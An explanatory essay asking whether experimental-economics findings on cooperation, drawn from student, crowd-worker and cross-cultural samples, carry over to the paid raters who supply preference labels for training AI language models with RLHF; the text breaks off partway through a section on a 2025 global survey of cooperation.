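# Do laboratory findings on cooperation carry over to crowdsourced human feedback for AI?

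## Cooperation games, participant pools and preference labels

Economists and psychologists study human cooperation largely through simple games with fixed rules, in which people can keep real money or give some of it up so that others do better. Researchers have run a growing number of these experiments since the early 1980s, mostly with university students, and now know a good deal about when people share, trust, contribute and punish.

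Companies that build AI language models collect human choices to train their models. They pay people, called raters, to read two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and then train the model to give the kind of answers raters pick. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some raters are crowd workers, who do small paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) or Prolific. Others work for firms that specialise in supplying such data. Raters are mostly not students, and they judge text instead of dividing money. Laboratory findings about cooperation could still be relevant to them, because raters also decide how much weight to give other people's interests and how carefully to work for an employer who may never check. How far the findings hold for raters is an empirical question, and the answer may differ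 between findings.

### Five games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose each starts with $2. A player who cooperates gives up the $2, and the experimenter pays the partner $4. A player who defects keeps the $2.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | Each gets $4 | Player 1 gets $0, Player 2 gets $6 |
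| Player 1 defects | Player 1 gets $6, Player 2 gets $0 | Each gets $2 |

Each player earns $2 more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect, they get $2 each, when they could have had $4 each by cooperating. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) gives the general form of this game: a temptation payoff T for defecting against a cooperator, a reward R for joint cooperation, a punishment P for joint defection and a "sucker's payoff" S for cooperating alone, with T > R > P > S. In the table these are $6, $4, $2 and $0.

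If the players meet only once, standard theory predicts that both defect. If they may meet again, a player can answer defection with defection in the next round. Suppose half of all players always defect and half play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Tit-for-tat earns more on average than always defecting once the chance of another round exceeds (T + P − S − R)/(T − S), which is two thirds for the payoffs above. In the experiments that Perc and colleagues review, people cooperate in the first round more often the further that chance is above the threshold.

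The public goods game extends the problem to a group, usually of four. Each member receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally. If the pot is doubled in a group of four, each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the person who gave it. Contributions measure cooperation within a group. In a single round, they average about half of the money, though many people give everything and many give nothing.

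In the dictator game, one player receives a sum such as $10 and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. The amount given measures generosity when the giver has nothing to gain from it.

In the ultimatum game, the stranger can refuse the offer, in which case neither player gets anything. Offers measure generosity under the threat of refusal, and refusals measure how much money people will give up to punish unfair treatment. About half of the players who are offered less than 30 percent of the money refuse it.

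In the trust game, one player sends any part of a sum of money to another. The experimenter triples the amount, and the receiver decides how much to send back. The amount sent measures trust and the amount returned measures trustworthiness, since the sender gains only if the receiver returns more than a third of the tripled amount.

Researchers use these games to study social preferences, meaning the weight people give to others' outcomes, to fairness, and to returning kindness or harm. They usually keep players anonymous and pay them a fixed fee for turning up plus a bonus that depends on everyone's choices. Players' choices depend on the rules. For example, people offer more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, so the amount someone gives in one game doesn't directly measure how generous they are in general.

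A study's participant pool is the group from which it recruits, such as the students of one university or the workers on one platform. Perc and colleagues note that the vast majority of experiments concern societies that are Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD). MTurk offers a more varied pool than a campus does, and one closer to the national population, but both pools can be WEIRD. A researcher who moves a study from an American campus to American crowd workers changes the participants' ages, schooling and incomes, but not their country.

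### From two answers to a trained model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the basic procedure in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect raters' choices and fit a second model to them. Finally, they use the second model's scores to train the first.

Raters enter at the middle step, where each rater sees a request and two answers and chooses one. The record of that choice is a preference label. Some interfaces also let raters mark how strongly they favour an answer, but developers commonly reduce the response to a plain choice before training. Labels are relative, so if both answers contain errors, the "chosen" one can simply be the less bad of the two. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), labels are judgments that people make under instructions, in a cultural context and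 under time pressure, and two reasonable raters may disagree. A rater may also reward a confident tone in an answer that is wrong.

Raters can compare only a tiny share of the answers that a model might give. Developers therefore fit a reward model, usually a language model that they have altered to output a single number, or score, for any answer to a given request. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

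P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers. Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73 times in 100. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give 0.73 again, because the formula uses only the difference.

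In training, the developers use the formula in reverse, starting with the raters' choices and looking for scores that make those choices as likely as possible. For each label, they compute a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to the rater's choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The developers adjust the reward model to lower the average penalty. If 73 of 100 raters choose A and 27 choose B, the best-fitting score difference for that pair is ln(73/27), almost exactly 1.

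In the last step, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. A rater's choice between two replies can therefore affect answers to requests that no rater has read. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the score represents whatever aspects of an answer the source of the labels happened to use. These could include fairness or length.

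Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the labels, a method called direct preference optimization. Labels can also come from experts, other AI models or automatic checks of a result. Lambert reports that the exact balance of human and AI labels used to train the latest models is unknown, although leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. It is therefore hard to say how much of any current model's behaviour comes from paid raters.

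### What can carry over from the laboratory

External validity is the extent to which a result holds for people, settings or tasks other than those studied. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) urged caution because people's choices depend not only on the money at stake but also on how closely others are watching, the context of the decision, and how participants and tasks were selected. All of these can differ between a student in a laboratory and a rater at home.

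A result may carry over from one participant pool to another in some respects but not others. In an invented example, students contribute 40 percent of their money in a public goods game and crowd workers contribute 55 percent, so the level of cooperation (how much of the behaviour a group shows) differs between the pools. When players can pay to punish low contributors, contributions rise by 20 percentage points in both pools. The treatment response (how much behaviour changes when the incentives or conditions change) therefore carries over even though the level does not. A third kind of result is a correlation between behaviours, which measures whether people who do more of one thing also do more of another, such as whether those who give most in the dictator game return most in the trust game.

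Two pools can match on any of these and differ on the others. For example, they might contribute the same amount, while one reacts strongly to punishment and the other hardly at all. Snowberg and Yariv (2021), in *Testing the Waters*, found similar correlations across student and non-student samples, but students' levels gave only bounds on those of other groups. Whether a gap in levels matters depends on how the result is used. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Beyond the lab* (2021), Snowberg gave the example of discounting, which means valuing a future reward less than an immediate one. The fact that students discount less than others matters if a policy depends on the actual rate, but not if it depends only on people discounting the future.

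Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, make a related distinction between the direction of an effect and its size. They argue that most experiments are meant to establish only a direction that holds in other settings, while much of the debate has been about size. For the size to carry over, each additional unit of the cause must add the same amount to the outcome, and nothing else in the setting may change that amount. For the direction to carry over, increasing the cause only has to move the outcome the same way at every level, as long as no other difference between the settings reverses the effect.

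Sometimes even the direction of a laboratory effect does not carry over to the field. In an all-pay charity auction, every bidder pays, including the losers. Laboratory studies found that such auctions raised more money than other fundraising methods, but field studies found the opposite because many potential donors declined to take part. The laboratory studies had assumed full participation. Kessler and Vesterlund regard this assumption as a flaw in the model behind the experiments, not in the laboratory method. That seems fair, but a charity that relied on the result would still have lost money. The case is relevant to raters because they can also drop a task they dislike, which the standard games don't allow.

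### Three questions about raters

The values question is whether raters' own cooperative values shape their labels. Suppose a user has inherited everything from their mother, although the user's brother gave up work to nurse her, and asks how to split the inheritance. One reply explains how to legally keep all of it, and the other proposes a share for the brother. A rater who would give away half the money in a dictator game may well prefer the second reply, or may set personal opinion aside and apply the company's instructions. Lambert lists as an open question whether crowd workers told to follow a set of preferences do so or follow "their innate values". To find out, a researcher must correlate game choices with labels from the same people, because the pool's average generosity doesn't show whether more generous raters label differently.

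The effort question is whether raters work carefully and honestly. A rater might earn 20 cents per comparison with nobody checking the work. Reading both replies takes three minutes, while picking the longer one takes five seconds and pays the same. This somewhat resembles the trust game, because the company hands over money and the rater decides what to give back. The likeness is loose, since raters who are tired or have unclear instructions produce poor labels even when they mean well. An employer mostly wants to know the treatment response, meaning whether labels improve when pay rises or when somebody checks a sample. Laboratory results on that point need care, because Kessler and Vesterlund report that gift exchange, in which workers repay generous wages with extra effort, is more common in laboratory experiments than in field experiments. In his own experiments, Kessler traced part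 of the gap to features of the job, such as how wealthy the firm is relative to the worker and how much the worker's effort achieves.

Rater pools are often narrow, and a narrow pool can misrepresent what the public prefers. Suppose 14 percent of raters are over 55, compared with 40 percent of the system's users, and that 80 percent of younger people but only 30 percent of older people choose reply A. The raters would then choose A 73 percent of the time (0.86 × 0.8 + 0.14 × 0.3), whereas the users would choose it 60 percent of the time (0.60 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0.3). This gap can arise even if every rater is careful and sincere, but it would disappear if both age groups chose A at the same rate.

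Now suppose a developer knows only that 73 of 100 labels favour A. The lopsided pool would produce that figure. A pool that matches the users exactly would also produce it if 73 people sincerely favour A because of how they see family duty and 27 see it differently. The figure could also come from a pool in which 46 raters read the replies and all favour A, while the other 54 click at random and split evenly (46 + 27 = 73). The best-fitting score difference is about 1 in each case, but the remedies differ. Recruiting older raters could help with the first pool and paying for attention with the third, but neither remedy would fix the other problem.

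This is why evidence on one question settles little about another. Raters who pass every attention check may all come from one country, and raters in a sample that matches the census may still answer at random. Random answering also weakens any correlation between game choices and labels, so a study may find no influence of values only because its raters were inattentive. Cooperative people may also be more careful and fonder of generous replies, in which case a developer who removed careless raters would unintentionally shift the values of the pool.

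Whether the influence of raters' values is a fault depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, raters who supply evidence about facts or a community's views, and raters who hold some authority over the system as representatives of the public. Coyne notes that OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, their 2022 model, to their own preferences, and they screened raters partly by agreement with themselves. Under that approach, a rater's private opinion about inheritance is noise, and the shortage of older raters matters only if it makes the pool worse at anticipating what the researchers want. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which left far more room for the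 raters' own values. If raters are supposed to represent the public, the shortage of older raters is a defect even when the labels are careful, and disagreement that a developer might otherwise attribute to carelessness may accurately reflect a divided public.

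## How students compare with crowd workers and the general public

Falk, Meier and Zehnder (2010), in *Did we Overestimate the Role of Social Preferences?*, counted the laboratory papers on social preferences in five economics journals from 2004 to 2009 and found that more than four fifths used students who had volunteered. Such students differ from the public in at least two ways that could affect how generously they play: they attend a university, and they chose to take part. Several research teams have therefore had students and other people play the same games for real money.

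### One survey, three participant pools

Snowberg and Yariv's comparison bears most directly on raters because one of their groups was made up of crowd workers. They gave people a survey of games, puzzles and choices about risk that took about 35 minutes, and paid them according to their answers. In spring 2015, 819 of the 899 undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) completed it. A year later, 995 American MTurk workers completed it, and in 2017 so did 1,001 people from a survey company's panel who matched the US population in age, income and gender. Since nine in ten Caltech students took part, the choice to volunteer can hardly explain how the students behaved. The other two groups were volunteers, and the group representing the public consisted of people who answer online surveys for money.

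In one dictator game, players divided 100 tokens. In two others, the experimenters doubled or halved whatever the player gave. Players also played two prisoner's dilemmas. To measure dishonesty, Snowberg and Yariv asked people to toss a coin five times and report the number of heads, and paid them 30 tokens for each head reported. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports would average 2.5.

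| Average in each group | Caltech students | MTurk workers | US representative sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given, out of 100 | 14 | 26 | 39 |
| Tokens given when each is doubled | 26 | 30 | 39 |
| Tokens given when each is halved | 9 | 25 | 39 |
| Defection in the prisoner's dilemma | 68% | 57% | 46% |
| Heads reported, out of 5 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

Students kept the most money, defected the most and probably lied the most. The representative sample was at the other end on all three measures, with MTurk workers in between. These gaps were not due to a few extreme players. In the dictator game, for any given amount, a larger share of the representative sample than of the students gave at least that much. Snowberg and Yariv therefore treat students as a lower bound on generosity, meaning that if students share money in an experiment, the public probably shares at least as much. How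 much more the public shares can't be inferred from the bound, since a student average of 14 would be compatible with a public average of either 20 or 39.

The students' figure is also lower than it would have been for newcomers. Many of them had first taken a version of the survey in autumn 2013, when they gave about as much as MTurk workers later did. By spring 2015 they gave far less, although their choices about risk had hardly changed. Students who joined after 2013 also seemed less generous, so Snowberg and Yariv suspected that students influenced one another. Much of the gap between students and MTurk workers may therefore come from experience with the game or contact with classmates who had played it. The gap between students and the representative sample is better supported because it already existed in 2013.

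The difference in pay is another possible explanation. A token was worth one cent to students and a third of a cent to everybody else, so the gap nearly disappears in cents, with the average student giving away 14 and the average member of the representative sample 13. But players seem to have thought in tokens. Snowberg and Yariv report in their *Online Appendix for "Testing the Waters"* that average choices barely changed when they reran the survey on MTurk in 2019 at half the pay. Random clicking can't explain the whole gap either, since it would lower defection only to 50 percent.

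Caltech's students are demographically unusual (62 percent are men), so Snowberg and Yariv also reweighted them to match the country. Reweighting by gender left average giving at 14 tokens and lowered defection from 68 to 67 percent. Reweighting by race raised giving to 16 tokens and lowered defection to 66 percent. The gap therefore doesn't come from the students' gender or racial mix. Age and schooling could still explain it, because reweighting can't make up for groups missing from the sample, such as 50-year-olds.

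The two games in which gifts were doubled or halved offer a rare comparison of how all three pools respond to a treatment. Snowberg and Yariv describe the response as similar across samples, but their averages suggest that its strength differed. Students gave almost three times as many tokens when each was doubled as when each was halved. MTurk workers gave a fifth more, and the representative sample gave the same number in both games. Testing only students would have suggested that how much people give depends heavily on whether their gifts are doubled or halved.

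Correlations between behaviours were more consistent across samples. Snowberg and Yariv compared 55 of them, and only four (7 percent) were significantly positive in one sample and significantly negative in another. In one of those four, MTurk workers who gave more were more confident in their guesses about the number of jellybeans in a jar, while students who gave more were less confident. All three samples agreed on 23 correlations, and the other 28 were not significant in one or two samples. The correlations closest to cooperation appeared in all three samples: people who gave more in the dictator games defected less in the prisoner's dilemma and reported fewer of the coin results that paid.

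Noise explains much of the partial disagreement. Snowberg and Yariv included pairs of nearly identical tasks, which perfectly consistent people would answer in the same way. One minus the correlation between the two answers therefore estimates how much of the variation is noise. For dictator giving it was 15 percent among students, 18 percent among MTurk workers and 37 percent in the representative sample. Noise shrinks correlations according to a standard formula:

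observed correlation = true correlation × √((1 − noise in first measure) × (1 − noise in second measure))

Suppose the true correlation between giving and some other trait is 0.4 in both groups, and that within each group both measures are equally noisy. A researcher would then observe a correlation of 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34 among students and 0.4 × 0.63 = 0.25 in the representative sample, where it would be harder to detect.

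### Other student and non-student samples

Caltech is an extreme case because it is small, selective and full of scientists, but studies elsewhere have mostly found similar results. At Oxford, Belot, Duch and Miller (2015), in *A comprehensive comparison of students and non-students in classic experimental games*, invited 63 students and 65 non-students to a new laboratory. They recruited the non-students through local shops, pubs and newspapers and from the university's non-academic staff. In the dictator game, students gave away an average of 16 percent of £10 and non-students 35 percent, and 57 percent of students gave nothing, compared with 17 percent of non-students. In the trust game, the first player could send £10 or nothing, and 35 percent of students sent it, compared with 82 percent of non-students. The money sent was tripled, and 56 percent of student receivers and 87 percent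 of non-student receivers were willing to split it evenly.

The public goods game produced a much smaller gap. First-round contributions averaged 9.9 tokens out of 20 among students and 11.1 among non-students, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. Over ten rounds, contributions fell by about half in both groups, to 4.8 and 5.4. Belot and colleagues see this as encouraging for researchers who mainly want to know the direction of an effect. They add that repetition isn't a proper treatment, and that groups with different preferences should be expected to differ in how strongly they react to incentives.

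*Self-selection and variations in the laboratory measurement of other-regarding preferences* (Anderson, Burks and colleagues, 2013) compared the kinds of cooperation shown by 100 students at a small-town campus in Minnesota and 92 adults from the surrounding community. Two players each had $5. The first could send all of it or nothing, the second could send back anything up to $5, and the experimenters doubled whatever either player sent. Everyone stated in advance how much they would return if the first player sent $5 and if the first player sent nothing. These answers let the researchers distinguish free riders, who return nothing either way, from conditional cooperators, who return money only if the first player sent $5, and unconditional cooperators, who send money even if the first player sent nothing.

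Among the townspeople, 79 percent were conditional or unconditional cooperators, compared with 63 percent of students. The gap arose because a much smaller share of students cooperated unconditionally. The odds of being a conditional cooperator rather than a free rider did not differ significantly between the groups. On this evidence, students are about as willing as other people to return cooperation, but less willing to cooperate with someone who has not cooperated first.

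In a trust game in Zurich, students returned less money than city residents but responded about as strongly to a partner's generosity. Falk, Meier and Zehnder (2011), in *Do Lab Experiments Misrepresent Social Preferences?*, had 295 students and 1,001 residents play the game, with both players starting with 20 Swiss francs. They invited people from random lists of student and resident addresses and used the same instructions and stakes for everyone. First players sent about 13 francs in both groups. Second players stated what they would return for every amount they might receive, and students returned 15 percent less than residents on average. Each extra franc sent raised the amount returned by about 1.6 francs among residents and 1.5 among students.

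Zurich students returned less, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once Falk and colleagues controlled for age, marriage, education, political views and a few other characteristics. The students seem to have returned less because they were young and unmarried rather than because of anything specific to university life.

Anderson and colleagues also review about a dozen earlier comparisons, with participants ranging from coffee-mill executives in Costa Rica to fishermen in Japan. Non-students were generally more cooperative than students, but the gap can depend on the game. In a comparison of American students with warehouse workers, the workers made high offers in both the ultimatum game and the dictator game, while the students did so only in the ultimatum game, where the other player could refuse.

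### A study that found no important difference

A research team in Granada, Spain, came to the more reassuring conclusion that students who volunteer for experiments do not differ in ways that make them unsuitable for studying social behaviour. According to *Heterogeneous Motives in the Trust Game*, the team collected its data in late 2010 by sending pairs of interviewers to the homes of a representative sample of the city's adults. Participants made five decisions in dictator, ultimatum and trust games, and one in ten, chosen by lot, received the money.

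The team analysed the decisions of 765 residents, with volunteers and non-volunteers among both the students and the non-students. This let the researchers estimate whether being a student changes behaviour in itself, separately from the effect of volunteering and with other things held equal. The Oxford and Caltech averages instead show whether a group of students behaves like a group of other people. The two groups' averages can differ even if being a student has no effect, as the Zurich results show.

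Some disagreement remains. Belot and colleagues still found large gaps in the dictator and trust games after adjusting for age, gender and cognitive ability, and the shortage of unconditional cooperators in Minnesota remained after a similar adjustment. Neither adjustment is very reliable. In Minnesota, the median student was about 20 and the median townsperson about 43, so the statistical model had few people of the same age to compare. The Granada comparison could have missed a modest difference because students are a minority of any city's adults. The unadjusted gap is more useful for predicting how an actual pool of raters will behave, because it includes any effects of age and income, which also apply to raters.

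### Volunteering and the laboratory setting

Levitt and List worried that people who volunteer for experiments are unusually cooperative or eager for approval. If so, people in general would be even less generous than the students, who were only modestly generous.

Cleave, Nikiforakis and Slonim (2010), in *Is There Selection Bias in Laboratory Experiments?*, tested whether students who take part in laboratory experiments differ from those who don't. Tutors in an economics course at the University of Melbourne ran either a trust game or a choice between lotteries in class, without advance notice. Of the students present, 98 percent took part, which gave the researchers choices from 1,173 students. They invited these students and another 254 who had played neither game, 1,427 in all, to sign up for laboratory experiments, and about 12 percent later came. Those who came had been as trustworthy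 in class as those who didn't, and had taken similar risks. In another version of the paper, Cleave and colleagues report that those who came had been less trusting, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that experiments attract cooperative people.

Falk and colleagues reached a similar result without using a game. Every student at the University of Zurich must decide each semester whether to give 5 francs to a fund for foreign students and 7 francs to a fund for needy ones. Of 16,666 undergraduates, 1,783 took part in at least one economics experiment. When they first enrolled, before any of them had been to the laboratory, the future participants gave 8.45 francs on average and the others gave 8.39. The donations appear to be a reasonable measure of generosity, since students who gave more to the funds also gave more in a separate laboratory game.

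At Caltech, the students who attended laboratory experiments most often were less generous than undergraduates overall. All undergraduates gave an average of 14 tokens out of 100, and those who had attended at least one experiment gave 12, a difference that could be due to chance. When Snowberg and Yariv weighted participants by how often they attended, the average fell to 9. Frequent participants also reported slightly more heads in their coin flips.

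Evidence about adults is scarcer but matters more for raters. Anderson and colleagues studied students, townspeople and 1,069 trainee truck drivers at a residential school in the Midwest. Trainees who declined to take part had to sit in a break room, and 91 percent took part. The truckers and the townspeople, who were recruited by poster, had about the same proportions of free riders and of both kinds of cooperators. Even if every trainee who declined had been a free rider, the difference between the two groups would not have been statistically significant. The townspeople also scored no higher than the truckers on a questionnaire measuring the need for social approval.

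Being in a laboratory also seems to matter little. In summer 2015, Snowberg and Yariv invited Caltech students to an experiment whose name gave no hint of its content. The students retook the survey at laboratory computers with the researchers in the room. Of the 97 who came, 96 had already taken it on their own. They gave 13 tokens online and 10 in the laboratory, and 68 percent defected online compared with 70 percent in the laboratory. Only puzzle scores rose noticeably, perhaps because of practice. With so few students, the experiment could have failed to detect a change of several tokens. The students also knew in both settings that they were taking part in research, so the comparison tests the effect of an experimenter's presence, not the effect of being studied.

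### What to expect from non-student raters

A company that gave its raters these games should expect them to share more and defect less than students do. MTurk workers would probably still be less generous than the public. They also differ from the public in age and income. In the 2016 sample, only 1 percent were 65 or older, compared with 13 percent of the representative sample, and almost a third had incomes below $20,000, compared with about a sixth. Raters at specialist firms may differ from both groups. If they are mostly recent graduates, they might behave more like students, but none of these studies included such raters.

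The direction of an effect is easier to predict than its size. A link found among students, such as the one between giving and cooperating, will probably have the same sign among crowd workers, though noise may make it look weaker. People outside universities also seem to repay generosity at least as readily as students, which gives some reason to expect that raters would respond to good treatment. The strength of their response is harder to predict, as the doubled and halved gifts show, and none of the games required anyone to work.

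The finding that volunteers resemble everyone else is harder to apply to crowd workers. Taking part in experiments is a small commitment for students, and the median Caltech participant attended two a year. Crowd workers may do paid tasks every day and depend on the income, and employers can drop those whose work they dislike. These pressures could select for quite different people. Snowberg and Yariv's MTurk averages include any effect of this selection, but cannot separate it from the effects of age or income.

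The games predict least about the labels themselves, because nobody in these studies judged an AI answer. In the inheritance example, raters who give 26 tokens may or may not favour a share for the brother more often than students who give 14. The averages also can't show whether crowd workers' labels are closer to the public's than students' labels would be, because two groups can give similar amounts to a stranger and still disagree about what a brother is owed.

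## How cooperation differs between societies

Nearly all the comparisons of students with other people took place in rich Western countries. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, the article that introduced the term WEIRD, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) argued that researchers can't assume people in these countries behave like the rest of humanity. They cited a count of participants in studies from leading journals in six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007. The United States supplied 68 percent of participants, and Western industrialized countries as a whole, which hold only 12 percent of the world's population, supplied 96 percent.

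Henrich and colleagues reviewed studies that ran the same test in several societies and found Westerners at one end of the range surprisingly often, so a narrow sample of Westerners can misrepresent people in general. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. American undergraduates saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari were not fooled. Westerners or industrialized populations were also outliers in fairness and cooperation, spatial reasoning, ideas about plants and animals, and how people think of themselves.

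The review also lists similarities, including the recognition of basic facial expressions and a rough sense of number. Many of its studies compared only two populations, and Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that such a study can't show which of the two is unusual. The evidence on cooperation covers more societies.

### Ultimatum games in small-scale societies

Around 2000, Henrich led a project in which 12 field researchers took the ultimatum game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. The stake was a day or two's wages. In industrialized societies, players typically offer about 44 percent of the money. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, reports average offers from 26 percent among the Machiguenga of Peru to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia, and refusals varied just as much.

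| Group | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza, Tanzania (small camps) | 27% | 8 of 29 |
| Tsimané, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Orma, Kenya | 44% | 2 of 56 |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51% | 0 of 51 |

Offers were higher in societies where people traded more in markets and where making a living required more cooperation. Together these two accounted for 68 percent of the variation in average offers, although that figure comes from fewer than 20 groups. An individual's age, sex and relative wealth did not predict offers.

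Henrich and colleagues suggest that players compared the game to familiar situations. Orma players called the public goods game a *harambee* game, after the village collections that pay for schools and roads, and contributed 58 percent of their money. Among the Au and the neighbouring Gnau, accepting a large gift puts the recipient in the giver's debt, and players refused offers above half about as often as low ones.

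Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, argue that results may vary because participants interpret the experiments differently, rather than because of deep psychological differences. If an Au player refuses a large offer because it resembles a burdensome gift, the refusal is weak evidence of how the same person, as a rater, would judge a chatbot's advice.

Where Westerners fall in the range also depends on whether they are students, who give less than other adults. In a later round of fieldwork, which Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan summarize, American adults who were not students gave more in the dictator game than any other group and nearly twice as much as the Hadza. But Tsimané players in the first project gave 32 percent, about twice as much as the students at Caltech or Oxford. This comparison suggests that Western students are not at the generous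 end of the human range, though it is rough because the stakes and procedures differed.

### Students and punishment in 16 cities

For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran public goods games with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Each player in a group of four received 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member. The groups played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what the others had contributed and could then pay to punish them. Each token spent on punishment took three from the punished player, who never learned who was responsible.

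If three members contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three earn 24 tokens each and the free rider earns 44. If each of the three then spends 4 tokens to punish the free rider, they end with 20 tokens each and the free rider ends with 8, which makes free riding worse than contributing. But the free rider can also spend 4 tokens to reduce a contributor's earnings by 12, which makes contributing less attractive. Herrmann and colleagues call it antisocial punishment when a player punishes someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher did.

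The table gives average contributions in nine of the cities.

| City | Tokens contributed without punishment, out of 20 | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Without punishment, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston and twice as much as those in Melbourne. The large gap between Boston and Muscat appeared only when players could punish one another. Punishment raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities, though the statistical evidence was weak in some of them. It made no significant difference in the other five. Earlier experiments of this kind in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase.

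Antisocial punishment, which means punishing people who contribute generously, explains much of the difference. Students punished free riders to a broadly similar extent everywhere, but in some cities they punished generous contributors just as harshly. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). Revenge seems to be one motive, since players punished high contributors more after being punished in the previous round.

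Antisocial punishment was also stronger in countries with a weak rule of law and in those where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. Henrich and colleagues note that behaviour in these games also correlates strongly with national income, and 16 cities are too few to separate such influences. They conclude that results from Zurich apply to other Western samples and to the Chinese one, but not much further. Athens complicates this conclusion because it had one of the highest levels of antisocial punishment.

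Herrmann and colleagues used students everywhere so that participants would be similar in age, education and social class. This makes society a more likely explanation for differences in the results. If they had compared students in Boston with fishermen in Oman, age or schooling could have explained the differences as easily as nationality.

The design includes only students, and the gap between students and other adults varies between societies. Suppose students contribute 40 percent in country A and 50 percent in country B, while other adults contribute 55 percent in A and 50 percent in B. Comparing students would make B look more cooperative, even though other adults, who are most of the population, contribute more in A. Comparing students may also understate the differences between societies, because students tend to be comparatively well off and educated wherever they live.

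### Levels and effects

Culture may matter less than these differences suggest. In an international project, researchers repeated 28 published psychology experiments with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories. *Many Labs 2* (2018) reports that 15 of the 28 effects appeared again, usually in a weaker form. The results depended more on which effect was tested than on where, and they differed little between WEIRD and less WEIRD samples. Effects that were close to zero overall rarely varied much from place to place.

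Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, including Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, dispute how much *Many Labs 2* shows about culture in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (2024). They note that 39 percent of the participants were in the United States and that all the samples came from universities or MTurk. The analysis also divided countries into just two groups, which put South Africa with China and India, and Chile with Germany and Sweden. In simulations, a project designed this way had little chance of detecting cultural differences. Yet when the researchers reanalysed the data with better measures of culture, the conclusions barely changed. *Many Labs 2* is therefore weak evidence that culture has no influence, but it suggests that many laboratory effects look similar among educated people in different countries.

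This is compatible with large differences in cooperation, because *Many Labs 2* mostly tested effects, such as whether a change in wording changes people's answers, whereas the ultimatum games measured levels. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, measured both in one experiment. They recruited 18,411 people through online panels, with samples representative of each country in age, gender and income. Participants played 12 rounds of a version of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a different partner. In each round, they had 10 units of money and could give any number to the partner, who received double. The partner was from the participant's own country, from another country, or of unknown nationality.

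Americans gave 48 percent of their units on average, while Filipinos gave 37 percent. Both gave more to compatriots by a similar amount, 0.23 standard deviations in the United States and 0.26 in the Philippines (a standard deviation measures how widely individual choices are spread). People favoured compatriots in all 42 countries, although the result was not statistically significant in three. The cultural distance between two countries predicted how much they differed in overall giving, but not how much they differed in favouritism.

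The money was hypothetical in most countries. In Brazil, India and Poland, Romano and colleagues randomly assigned some people to play for real money and found no difference between them and those playing for hypothetical money in overall giving or favouritism.

The effect of a treatment can also differ between societies. Punishment nearly tripled contributions in Melbourne but didn't raise them in Muscat. This may be because players in the punishment game react to one another. A student in Muscat who expects retaliation may hold back, and others may respond by contributing less too. Such reactions couldn't build up in the experiment on compatriots, because participants weren't told what their partners did.

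### Larger and more representative samples

Until recently, no cooperation experiment had drawn representative samples from most of the world. In *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025) added a cooperation experiment to the Gallup World Poll, an international survey, and collected decisions from 50,339 people in 125 countries. In the American version, each participant could take $100 or $70. If both they and an anonymous partner from the same country took $70, the researchers would donate $400 to a charity that fights global warming. In 114 countries the choice could lead to real payments, but only for a tenth of the participants in one randomly chosen country.

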